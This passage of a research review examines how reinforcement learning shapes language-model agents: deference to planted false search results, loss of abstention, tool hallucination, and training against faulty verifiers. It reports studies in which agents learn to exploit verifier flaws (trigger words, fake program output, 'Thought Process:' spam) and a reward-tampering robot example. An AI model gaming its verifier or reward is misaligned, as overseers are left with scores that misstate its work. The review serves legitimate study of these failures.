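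It is clearer that exact-match training did not remove the trust the starting models already had. Both the starting models and the trained agents gave up about 60 to 70 percent of their right answers when faced with eight echoes. The starting models were instruction-tuned, so their trust may come from an earlier stage of training, but these experiments can't show which one.

Training did change how the agent came to defer. The next table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B before and after exact-match training, using only the questions each version answered correctly with the clean collection.

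| | Before, 1 echo | Before, 8 echoes | After, 1 echo | After, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the primary passage | 52.6 | 20.1 | 72.0 | 31.2 |
| Deferred after finding it | 39.2 | 30.8 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| Deferred without finding it | 52.2 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 81.9 |

Training helped the agent find the primary passage more often, and agents that find it are much less likely to defer. With eight echoes, this alone would have lowered deference by about four points. But training also made the agent more credulous when it missed the passage. It then gave the planted answer 82 percent of the time, up from 70 percent, which raised deference by about eight points.

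Much of the damage happens before the agent has seen both sides. When eight false echoes filled the top search results, Search-R1 searched about 1.9 times per question instead of 2.5. True echoes reduced its searches by the same amount, so it seems to have stopped because it had an answer, good or bad. GPT-5.4 did much the same in DRNoise after finding a single false review. In a reliable collection, stopping early is harmless or even useful, and eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26 percent to 48–57 percent.

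Stopping early is only part of the explanation. The researchers forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches, with a search engine that never returned the same passage twice. It found the primary passage on 29.5 percent of questions instead of 14.0 percent, but deference fell only from 64.4 to 55.5 percent. Extra searches don't help much if the agent uses them to look up the false answer. In an ordinary run, Search-R1 was asked who wrote a song by the performer of "The Story". It read planted pages that named Tim Hanseroth and used its next search to look him up. He is a songwriter for that performer, Brandi Carlile, so the search appeared to confirm the claim, but the right answer was his twin, Phil.

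### Why abstention disappears

An agent that has found only doubtful evidence could abstain, but an exact-match reward discourages this by giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

To measure the effect, Yang, Zeng and Li queried the search engine repeatedly and masked relevant passages that stated the answer until no more came up. The right response was then to abstain, which the prompt allowed. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47 percent of these questions. Within 100 steps of exact-match training, the rate fell to between 3 and 14 percent, depending on the run.

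The 47 percent figure overstates how careful the starting model was. Every model in the study abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so Qwen2.5-7B must also have declined about 40 percent of the questions whose answers were in the collection. Much of the caution that training removed was indiscriminate, but training removed the useful caution as well.

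How much less an agent abstains after training seems to depend on whether it could abstain during training. Search-R1 abstained on only 0.2 percent of the questions with missing evidence under its own prompt, which doesn't offer that option, but on 36.6 percent under a prompt that does. Training Qwen2.5-7B under a prompt that offered the option lowered its rate to as little as 1.4 percent. This is likely because training can only discourage behavior that the agent tries.

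Agents may also defer more partly because they have stopped abstaining. An agent that has learned never to abstain will usually repeat echoes if it finds nothing else.

### Calling a tool and believing it

Several studies find that agents call tools more often after reinforcement learning, but the number of calls isn't a reliable measure of how much an agent trusts the results. An agent can run a search it doesn't need and ignore the result, or make a single sensible call and believe a false result.

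*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models prompted to use tools with the same models after GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B's tool calls rose from 0.62 to 1.13 per mathematics problem and from 1.49 to 2.54 per knowledge question. Its accuracy in mathematics also rose, from 37.0 to 51.7 percent, so many of the extra calls were probably useful. Others were not, since a modified training method made 18 to 25 percent fewer calls than GRPO and still improved performance. Among other changes, the modified method ensured that some attempts at every question used no tools. Such attempts are rare in ordinary agent training, so the algorithm seldom compares answers reached with and without tools.

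An outcome reward does not penalize a needless tool call if the answer is right, and such calls can become a habit through mere association. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In one version, every factual question carried an irrelevant label that looked like a reference to a web index. After training, the researchers tested the agent on school mathematics problems. Its search rate was 40.1 percent with the same label and 0.9 percent without it. An agent trained without labels had a search rate of at most 3.9 percent on mathematics, so the outcome reward alone produced little needless searching of this kind.

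Needless tool calls can also lead to false beliefs. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tracked questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly with two tool calls or fewer early in GRPO training. Late in training, the agent made substantially more calls on the same questions, and misleading search results had made some of its answers wrong. The harm seems small with an ordinary search engine, though. The paper's method includes extra training on questions that the agent gets right only without tools, and removing it lowered average accuracy by just 0.3 points.

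Tool calls don't always increase during training. In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six kinds of task and found opposite trends in web search and databases. The search agents made many more calls as training went on, because they needed information that they couldn't memorise. The database agents wrote queries in SQL, a language for retrieving records, and could run a query to see whether the result looked right, but after several dozen training steps they ran these checks much less often. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's gradually memorising what results to expect. Whatever the cause, the checking model predicts such a decline when a check rarely changes the answer. Training may remove calls that only verify something while keeping those that supply missing information.

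Training can also lead an agent to act as though it has a tool that it doesn't have. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, call this tool hallucination, a term that also covers using an irrelevant tool. They collected requests that only one tool could answer, such as the current time in a named village, and withheld that tool. Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated a tool in 34.8 percent of cases. After GRPO on tool-use tasks that required the model to reason in writing before acting, the rate was 90.2 percent. Training only on school mathematics problems, without tools, also raised the rate.

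Yin and colleagues link the increase to reasoning more than to reinforcement learning in general. The same training without written reasoning raised the rate only to 41.4 percent. That comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because the model also learned much less without reasoning. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the model that reasoned reached 0.45.

Reasoning may make an agent more likely to invent a tool but less likely to believe a false return. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised its rate of tool hallucination from 36.2 to 56.8 percent when only an irrelevant tool was available. But in experiments with corrupted tools by Yang, Song and colleagues, the thinking versions of two other Qwen3 models adopted plausible false search results less often than the ordinary versions. The rate was 57.7 percent instead of 75.7 percent for the larger model,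 and 63.1 percent instead of 81.9 percent for the smaller one. A rise in tool hallucination is therefore not evidence that an agent has become more willing to believe its tools.

### What remains unknown about frontier models

The agents that Yang, Zeng and Li trained had 3 to 8 billion parameters and practised on one collection of Wikipedia passages. A frontier model may have trained with many more kinds of tools, some of them unreliable. The checking model predicts that the habit of checking would persist if those tools failed often enough and checking took little enough effort.

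Yang, Song and colleagues tested four finished frontier models, and all four clearly trusted false search results too much. They did not test the same models before reinforcement learning, so their results cannot show whether that training raised the models' trust, lowered it or left it unchanged.

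## What happens when the reward itself is wrong?

An agent that doubts a search result can search again or compare the result with what it already knows. It can't do the same with its reward during training. If it correctly suspects that the answer key is wrong and gives the right answer instead, it scores badly, and training makes that behaviour rarer. So the people who run the training have to decide how much to trust the reward.

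### Rewards from a faulty sensor

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave an early formal account of this problem. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. Their model, the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, gives each state s a true reward R(s), which is what the designers care about, and a corruption function Cₛ, which turns the true reward into the one that the agent observes:

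R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

In most of the house, Cₛ changes nothing. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

Without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can reliably learn the true reward. For any house, imagine a second one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the sensors report the same numbers as in the first. The robot can't tell the two houses apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two houses add up to 1 at every step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this pairing to prove that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum possible. Regret is the true reward that a policy misses compared with the best policy for that house. Without such an assumption, a robot that avoids the shower because the reward looks too good is guessing, since the shower sensor may be fine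 and the kitchen sensor broken.

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. In some environments with only two corrupt states, even an agent that treats observed rewards purely as evidence about the true ones does almost as badly as possible. The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never receives a report that contradicts a corrupt one.

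### Learning about a state from elsewhere

*Decoupled feedback* lets an agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state, for example from a person who evaluates a described situation. Suppose there are two states, and at most one of them corrupts the reports that the agent receives there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a report about each state only while in that state. If the reports are 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), because either report could be false. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives reports about both states in each state. If it receives (0, 1) both times, those must be the true rewards, since any other values would mean that both states corrupt reports.

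Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from reports received in either one state known to be safe or more than 2q states. In the second case, the correct reports outnumber the false ones, so a majority vote gives the right value. The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, and that all uncorrupted reports agree.

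Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The method is now mainly of historical interest. In each state, the agent's policy independently produces two actions. The agent carries out one, while a supervisor rates the other, called the *query*, and training reinforces only the query. Suppose one action presses a button that adds 10 to the supervisor's rating. In ordinary training, that action would receive the extra 10 and become more likely. With decoupled approval, when the agent presses the button, the extra 10 goes to the query instead. The bonus is equally likely whichever action is the query, so it cancels out of the average update and doesn't make pressing the button more likely.

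The cancellation works only if tampering changes the ratings of all queries by the same amount. The supervisor must also be able to judge the long-term consequences of an action the agent didn't take. Decoupled approval addresses agents that interfere with their feedback. It doesn't help when a verifier accepts a particular wrong answer, because that error depends on the answer. Most recent work on faulty rewards for language models concerns errors of this kind.

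### Random errors and the sign of J

A verifier's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct attempts it accepts, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of incorrect attempts it accepts. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect attempts at the same rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the verifier's errors are random, the sign of J determines whether GRPO makes a model better or worse.

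Suppose that a share a of the attempts at a question are right, and that an accepted attempt earns 1 and a rejected one 0. The expected reward over all attempts is a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR. A right attempt earns TPR on average, which exceeds the overall average by

TPR − [a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR] = (1 − a)J

A wrong attempt earns FPR on average, and the same subtraction gives −aJ. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of these numbers but not their sign. Right attempts therefore score above average and become more likely if J is positive, but wrong attempts do if J is negative.

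Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of right attempts and 30 percent of wrong ones, so J = 0.6, and the model gets a question right half the time. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Right attempts then have an average advantage of 0.61 and wrong ones −0.61, compared with 1 and −1 under a perfect verifier. Training still pushes the model toward right attempts, but less strongly. If the verifier instead accepts 50 percent of right attempts and 60 percent of wrong ones, J = −0.1. The average advantage is then about −0.10 for right attempts and 0.10 for wrong ones, so training makes the model worse.

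Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and adding random errors to the verifier. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| TPR | FPR | J | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
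| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16 |

The model improved whenever J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero, and lost almost all of its ability when J was −0.1. This loss is surprisingly severe for such a small negative J, possibly because answers over the length limit automatically scored zero, which may have made the verifier worse than its nominal rates. In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives seem to do more harm than false negatives, though the difference is small.

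In the theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, and noise only slows training. The experiment can't confirm this, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. The prediction also changes if training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as many versions of GRPO do. The penalty and the reward then balance at an accuracy that depends on J, so a noisier verifier lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

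Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated a good deal of random noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a group of attempts, which flips the sign of every advantage in the group. The average advantage is then (1 − 2p) times its noise-free value, or 0.6 times at p = 20 percent. At this rate, the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.2, so J, the difference between them, is also 0.6.

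With noise of up to 20 percent, the model's average score on held-out problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0 percent it reached with clean rewards. At 30 percent it was about two points lower, and at 40 percent it fell substantially. The one-point figure is uncertain because there were only 90 held-out problems. The 95 percent interval at 20 percent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise also did not affect a separate penalty for failing to put the code in the required format. The untrained model scored 48.7 percent partly because it often didn't finish its answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish and format them.

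### Errors that an agent can learn to exploit

Random noise in the reward is relatively mild because it doesn't depend on what the agent writes. A wrong attempt that gets rewarded by chance is no more likely than any other wrong attempt to be rewarded next time, so the agent can't learn a habit that makes these errors more frequent.

The overall J also doesn't show whether errors always affect the same questions. Suppose that right and wrong attempts are equally common on every question, and that a verifier is perfect on 70 percent of questions. On the rest, it accepts two thirds of right attempts and every wrong one. Its overall TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.3, so its J is 0.6, as in the worked example. But on the faulty 30 percent of questions, J is −1/3 and training consistently pushes the agent toward wrong answers. The answer key with the transposed Icelandic digit would have the same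 effect on a single question, rewarding agents that believed the faulty page over agents that checked it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a verifier's error random if it depends only on whether the attempt is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the attempt contains. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that was correct except for one deliberate flaw. In one version, it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another, any answer containing "python".

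*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 85.6 percent with a perfect verifier, 64.3 percent when the trigger word was "Certainly" and 0.6 percent when it was "python". With "Certainly", the models began with the word and then mostly worked through the sum as before, whereas with "python" they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

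J doesn't predict this collapse. The flawed verifier accepted every right answer, so its TPR was always 1 and J could never be negative. The derivation fails because it treats all wrong attempts alike. Suppose a model gets 20 percent of sums right when it works them out normally and 2 percent when it writes imaginary Python. Attempts with Python always earn 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average, so training favours Python and accuracy falls towards 2 percent. Once every attempt contains Python, all rewards are equal and GRPO has no training signal left.

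Whether a trigger does this much damage depends on how common it is at the start and whether the accompanying behaviour helps or hurts accuracy. Egashira and colleagues found that common triggers led to collapse when tied to bad answers and to a plateau when tied to good ones. Rare triggers tied to bad answers tended to disappear, because the model learned to avoid the behaviour before it found the loophole.

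The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models ended up performing. Accuracy plateaued when the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. A verifier that accepted near misses in only one direction made fewer errors at first but produced worse models, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low.

Systematic false negatives were less harmful, since the agent earns more reward by avoiding whatever triggers the error. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. But Gupta and Joshi note that when false negatives cover a whole subject, the model gets no learning signal there and stops improving.

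The triggers in these experiments were artificial, but real verifiers have similar weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. After training against this judge, the agent produced nothing but "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. Plesner and colleagues saw a less extreme case when they replaced the MBPP tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the agent's score peaked at 87.1 percent. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 percent and then declined while the judge's ratings kept rising. This looks like exploitation, but there was only one run with each judge, and the results don't show what the agent learned to exploit.

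### Errors that repeat but don't spread

A test suite with gaps accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors are systematic, but the agent may still be unable to learn to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a stricter set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang specified the main comparisons before collecting the data.

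The original tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points, but agents trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than agents trained on the stricter tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The scores on new tasks came from the stricter tests, which should have favoured the agents trained on that kind of test, so the small gap is fairly convincing for this model and length of training. The stricter tests were imperfect too. Zhang checked the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed real bugs in only about 48 percent.

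The share of falsely rewarded programs also didn't grow during training. Most of the wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the task, the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the largest category contained 55 different programs. This suggests that, unlike with the word "python", there was no single trick that worked across tasks. But the experiment trained a small model for 400 steps, and a stronger model might find tricks that this one didn't.

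GRPO's comparison of several attempts might seem to provide some protection, since one mistaken verdict has little effect on a group's average. That works only if the verifier's mistakes on different attempts are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors in a group. Eight attempts then carry about as much information about the error rate as

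8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. Errors clustered most strongly in answers such as square roots, intervals and symbolic expressions, where all eight attempts are likely to take a form that the verifier handles badly. Some of the correlation may just reflect differences in difficulty between questions, which Xin did not separate out.

Correlation within a group isn't necessarily harmful, however. Plesner and colleagues reversed 10 percent of the verdicts, and Qwen3 8B reached 88.3 percent when they reversed whole groups, which makes the errors perfectly correlated, and 86.3 percent when they reversed individual attempts. The difference is uncertain because they reversed individual attempts in only two runs, but it makes sense. A reversed group trains the model in the wrong direction once, and the next encounter with the same question is likely to correct it, whereas a verifier that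 can't parse square roots makes the same mistake every time. Repetition over time is therefore probably a bigger problem than correlation within a group.

### Why training records can't reveal accepted errors

Could a developer detect a faulty verifier by watching the training closely? Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that in general this is impossible if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training discussed here.)

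A verifier could accept the same answers in two cases, one where they are all right and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the questions, answers, rewards and parameter updates follow the same probabilities in both cases. An alarm based on those records would go off equally often in both. Even a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't tell from the records which ones they are, and so can't guarantee that a correction will reduce wrong answers without also reducing right ones.

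The result covers every pattern of correctness consistent with the verdicts, including very implausible ones. In practice, a developer who sees thousands of outputs that consist of "Thought Process:" will know something has gone wrong. But that conclusion comes from the developer's own idea of a right answer, which the verifier didn't supply.

Moya and colleagues call such extra information an *audit*, meaning a check of whether a particular accepted answer is right. Their method calculates which change to the model would most reduce the errors found by audits, then removes any part of that change that would affect how fast the verifier's overall acceptance rate grows. They assume the verifier never rejects a right answer, so the accepted answers are all the right ones plus the errors. A correction that lowers the errors without changing total acceptance must therefore raise the right answers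 by the same amount.

In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint in which only those two digits were right. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers to new questions, but only 2.2 percent were right. When every accepted answer was audited during training, 97.2 percent were right. When a random quarter of accepted answers was audited, 95.2 percent were right.

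Auditing a quarter may have been enough because most of the errors probably came from copying the hint, so correcting some of them discouraged the rest. The formal guarantee requires audits to cover all accepted errors. A verifier with many unrelated gaps, like the MBPP tests, would probably need more audits for the same benefit.

Audits can also be occasional training steps with a reliable verifier. Egashira and colleagues found that using one for every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the collapse caused by a harmful trigger required every second step to use the reliable verifier. In most cases the agents still used the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct working. The flawed verifier then accepted everything they produced, so all further learning came from the reliable one.

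Checking the verifier before training takes less work. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. The counts predicted well which tasks would later give false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But this check can only find mistakes the model already makes, so it would miss a trick the agent discovers during training.

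An audit plays the same role as the safe state in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, so it must be reliable. Reliable audits are easy to set up for arithmetic but harder for the long tasks that agents perform. Gupta and Joshi report that a persistent attacker could find an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. They found no study that trained agents on such tasks to see whether the agents learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

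## Does practice with faulty tools teach an agent to doubt them?

An agent that trains on reliable tools has little reason to learn to check them, so an obvious remedy is to train it on unreliable ones. Roboticists use a similar method called *domain randomization*. A robot that learns to handle objects in a simulator may fail in a real workshop, where friction, lighting and the objects' weights are slightly different. Developers therefore vary features like these at random during training, over a range wide enough that it is likely to include the real workshop's conditions. Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to language-model agents by varying requests, tool descriptions and tool returns.

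### Choosing the faults

A developer who wants to randomize tools has to decide which faults to include, how often and at which step they occur, and whether the agent can still find the right answer. In the checking model, more faults in the training tools make checking more worthwhile. But if a tool gives the same false answer however the agent asks, and the agent has no other way to find the right one, checking can't correct the error, so practice with that fault can't teach the agent to check, however common it is. The step matters too, because if only the first call ever failed, an agent could learn to distrust first calls and believe all the others.

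*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called NoisyAgent. Tools sometimes fail, cut their output short, add irrelevant details or return misleading information, and simulated users are sometimes vague or inconsistent. Every task stays solvable. Training starts without this noise. Whenever the agent's success rate with one type of noise comes within five percentage points of its rate without it, the method makes that noise harsher and more common, up to half of all attempts.

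NoisyAgent also calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose all four clean attempts at a task succeed, but only one of four noisy attempts does. If all eight were in one group, GRPO would give each of the five successes an advantage of 0.77. With separate groups, the clean attempts have no effect because they all earned the same reward, and the one noisy success gets 1.73. Training then concentrates on whatever that attempt did differently.

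On retail customer-service tasks with similar noise, Qwen3-8B succeeded 31.8 percent of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 36.4 percent after NoisyAgent. Qwen3-32B succeeded 37.7 and 43.2 percent of the time. NoisyAgent also improved performance on clean tasks. But these scores combine all kinds of noise, including noise from users, so we can't tell from them whether the agents got better at spotting a misleading tool result.

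### Recovering from loud faults

The evidence is clearer for faults that produce an explicit error. Zhou and colleagues started from ToolRL, a public recipe that uses GRPO to teach Qwen2.5-3B to pick the right tool and fill in its parameters. Their version, ToolRL-DR, replaces the 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones. Some have typos in the user's request, some add a second tool with the same name, and some attach misleading notes about a tool's cost or speed. No tool fails during training, but in the test the first tool call returns a runtime error, such as a timeout, and the agent has to recover on its next turn.

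| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy without faults (%) | Accuracy after a runtime error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| ToolRL (clean examples) | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| ToolRL-DR (altered examples) | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Runtime errors lowered the ToolRL agent's score by 31.5 points and the ToolRL-DR agent's by 23.1, so randomization reduced the loss by about 27 percent without any practice on such errors. However, the untrained model lost only 23.7 points. About half of ToolRL-DR's advantage over ToolRL in the last column just recovers what was lost by training on clean examples. Imitating clean examples did far more damage, presumably because none of them shows what to do after a failure. A version of ToolRL-DR that kept about half of the clean examples lost 23.2 points, so altering every example did not help further here.

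In 1,194 tests with runtime errors, the ToolRL agent gave up without another tool call 380 times and made a wrong call 428 times. The ToolRL-DR agent gave up about 240 times and made about 462 wrong calls. These numbers fit well with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the ToolRL-DR agent had become more persistent.

Too many tool failures can make training harder. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips within a budget and other constraints. Some tool calls failed at random and returned a message that the tool was unavailable. Failure rates of up to 5 percent made little difference. At 10 percent, training was slower and less stable, and the final agent did clearly worse.

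The successful runs that the model had imitated beforehand averaged about nine tool calls. If failures are independent, 61 percent of nine-call attempts include at least one failure at a 10 percent failure rate, compared with 37 percent at a 5 percent rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that at the higher rate, the agent completes too few successful attempts to learn from. They tested the agents only with working tools, so their experiment measures how much practising with failures harms performance when tools work, but not whether it helps when tools fail later.

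*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a much higher fault rate and controlled what kind of recovery each task required. In some tasks, retrying could work. In others, the environment blocked one tool throughout, and the agent had to switch to another that gave the same information. In the rest, the environment blocked every route, so the correct response was to stop and pass the problem on. Calls to the remaining tools also had a 40 percent chance of a fault, with at most five such faults per task. Six of the nine kinds of fault were loud. The three silent ones were partial data, stale data and factual errors.

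Qwen3-4B was trained on 937 retail tasks. Without help, the model rarely recovered from tool errors, which would have left reinforcement learning few recoveries to learn from. Its prompt therefore included notes that listed substitute tools, gave rules for retrying and stopping, and reported how often the model had previously recovered from each error. On 402 new tasks, the untrained model succeeded 64.3 percent of the time without faults and 20.1 percent with them. Training raised the success rate with faults to 26.4 percent even without the notes. But giving the notes to the untrained model raised it to 36.9 percent, and combining training with the notes raised it to 40.8 percent.

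In this single training run, the written advice therefore helped more than twice as much as the training. The agent earned no reward for stopping when every route was blocked, so the experiment can't show that it learned when to give up.

### Retrying is not doubting

An agent can respond to a fault that produces an error message without judging whether any tool output is true. It could recover from every runtime error in AgentRobustBench by choosing the right tool and repeating the call whenever an error message appeared, while still believing every output that doesn't look like an error. Such an agent would never question a wrong population figure. Repeating the request also wouldn't help with the research APIs that Dip and colleagues tested, because they ignored the same misnamed filter every time.

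The results by fault type in *Bench2Robust* fit this distinction. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the untrained model, the same model with the notes, and the trained model with the notes.

| Fault | Untrained | Untrained, with notes | Trained, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Partial data | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Stale data | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
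| Factual error | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

Training and notes together added 26 to 29 points for server errors and timeouts, but only 6 for factual errors. The notes alone seem to have slightly lowered performance on factual errors, perhaps because their advice mostly applies once the agent knows that a call has failed. The 10.5 points that training added on top of the notes for factual errors are encouraging, but some of that gain may come from better handling of obvious faults such as timeouts rather than better detection of false data, since a single task could contain several faults.

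### Unhelpful documents and false ones

Search agents can also practise with poor search results. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, replaced the search engine during training with a language model that wrote five short documents for each query. The prompt to this model asked for either "useful" or "noisy" documents, and changing that one word changed their quality. The probability of noisy documents at training step i, out of m steps, was

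pᵢ = pₛ + (pₑ − pₛ) × (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

where pₛ and pₑ are the starting and final probabilities and b is 4 by default. If the probability rises from 0 to 50 percent, for example, it is only about 17 percent halfway through training. The agent can therefore learn the basics of searching before the results get much worse.

Agents trained this way did as well as or better than agents trained with a real search engine when the simulator had at least 7 billion parameters. To teach the simulator the difference between useful and noisy documents, Sun, Qiao and colleagues collected real search results and had a language model judge whether each contained enough information to answer the query. Those that didn't became the examples of noise, so a "noisy" document here is unhelpful but not necessarily false. An agent can learn from such documents to keep searching when a page doesn't help.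 The recoveries on HotpotQA showed that agents already do this fairly well. *ZeroSearch* didn't test the harder case, a page with a direct but false answer.

### Training on false search results

Yang, Song and colleagues measured how often agents adopt corrupted returns, and also tried to train agents not to adopt them. They tested four training recipes on three open-weight models, using synthetic search results and questions about facts, many of which change over time.

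Two recipes used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example runs. The first used 194 successful runs by Qwen3-30B with correct search results. The second added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B resisted a false result. The third recipe used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to another response to the same prompt. Each of its 327 pairs contrasted an answer that resisted a false result with one that adopted it. The fourth used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on 452 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted version of the search results. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

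The researchers then repeated their search test, which has 418 questions and plausible false answers. The table shows how many percentage points each recipe added to or subtracted from the adoption rate. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Recipe | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, correct results only | −1.2 | +12.1 | −6.1 |
| SFT, with examples of resistance | −4.5 | +9.7 | +4.4 |
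| DPO | −4.7 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −2.5 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

DPO was the only training recipe that made all three models adopt fewer false answers. The largest drop was 4.7 points, in Qwen3-30B, but that model still adopted 78.4 percent of the false answers, and its accuracy with correct search results fell by 1.7 points. GRPO barely changed accuracy with correct search results, but it raised adoption of false answers in two of the three models. The 95 percent interval excludes zero only for DPO on Qwen3-30B, so the other DPO and GRPO changes may be due to chance.

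The SFT recipes harmed GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy with correct results also fell by 9 to 11 points. Imitating runs written by a different model may have disrupted its own way of working. Gemma-4-31B, trained on the same runs, lost 4 to 7 points of accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation on Gemma-4-12B, in which a student model generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to the same words. Between 10 and 80 percent of the training prompts contained corrupted search results, depending on the version. Adoption rose from 79.1 percent to between 80.6 and 82.2 percent, and accuracy with correct search results fell from 93.1 percent to between 58.6 and 73.0 percent.

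Those adoption rates count only runs in which the agent received the false answer, which fell from 359 of 418 before distillation to between 91 and 180 afterwards. The distilled agents may have searched less often, or less successfully, while remaining just as likely to believe what they found. They repeated fewer false answers in total, but only by losing much of the tool's benefit.

### Why the reward for right answers did so little

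The GRPO result seems surprising, since half of the training prompts contained false information and only correct answers earned a reward. The run's small scale may partly explain the result. It took 226 steps, with four attempts per prompt, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The design also gave the agent few opportunities to learn to doubt.

Each attempt began from a fixed search result that the agent hadn't chosen. In 113 of the 904 prompts, a quarter of the corrupted ones, one search result gave the false answer and four gave the right one, so the agent could compare them. In the other corrupted prompts, the agent's main fallback was its own memory. If it didn't know the answer, all four attempts were likely to fail, and GRPO then provided no training signal.

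Even when the agent did learn, the reward had the same weakness as exact match: wrong answers and abstentions both earned zero. This gave the agent no reason to stop repeating false answers to questions it couldn't otherwise answer, and those answers still count towards the adoption rate. DPO directly trains the agent to resist false answers rather than adopt them, which may be why it did slightly better.

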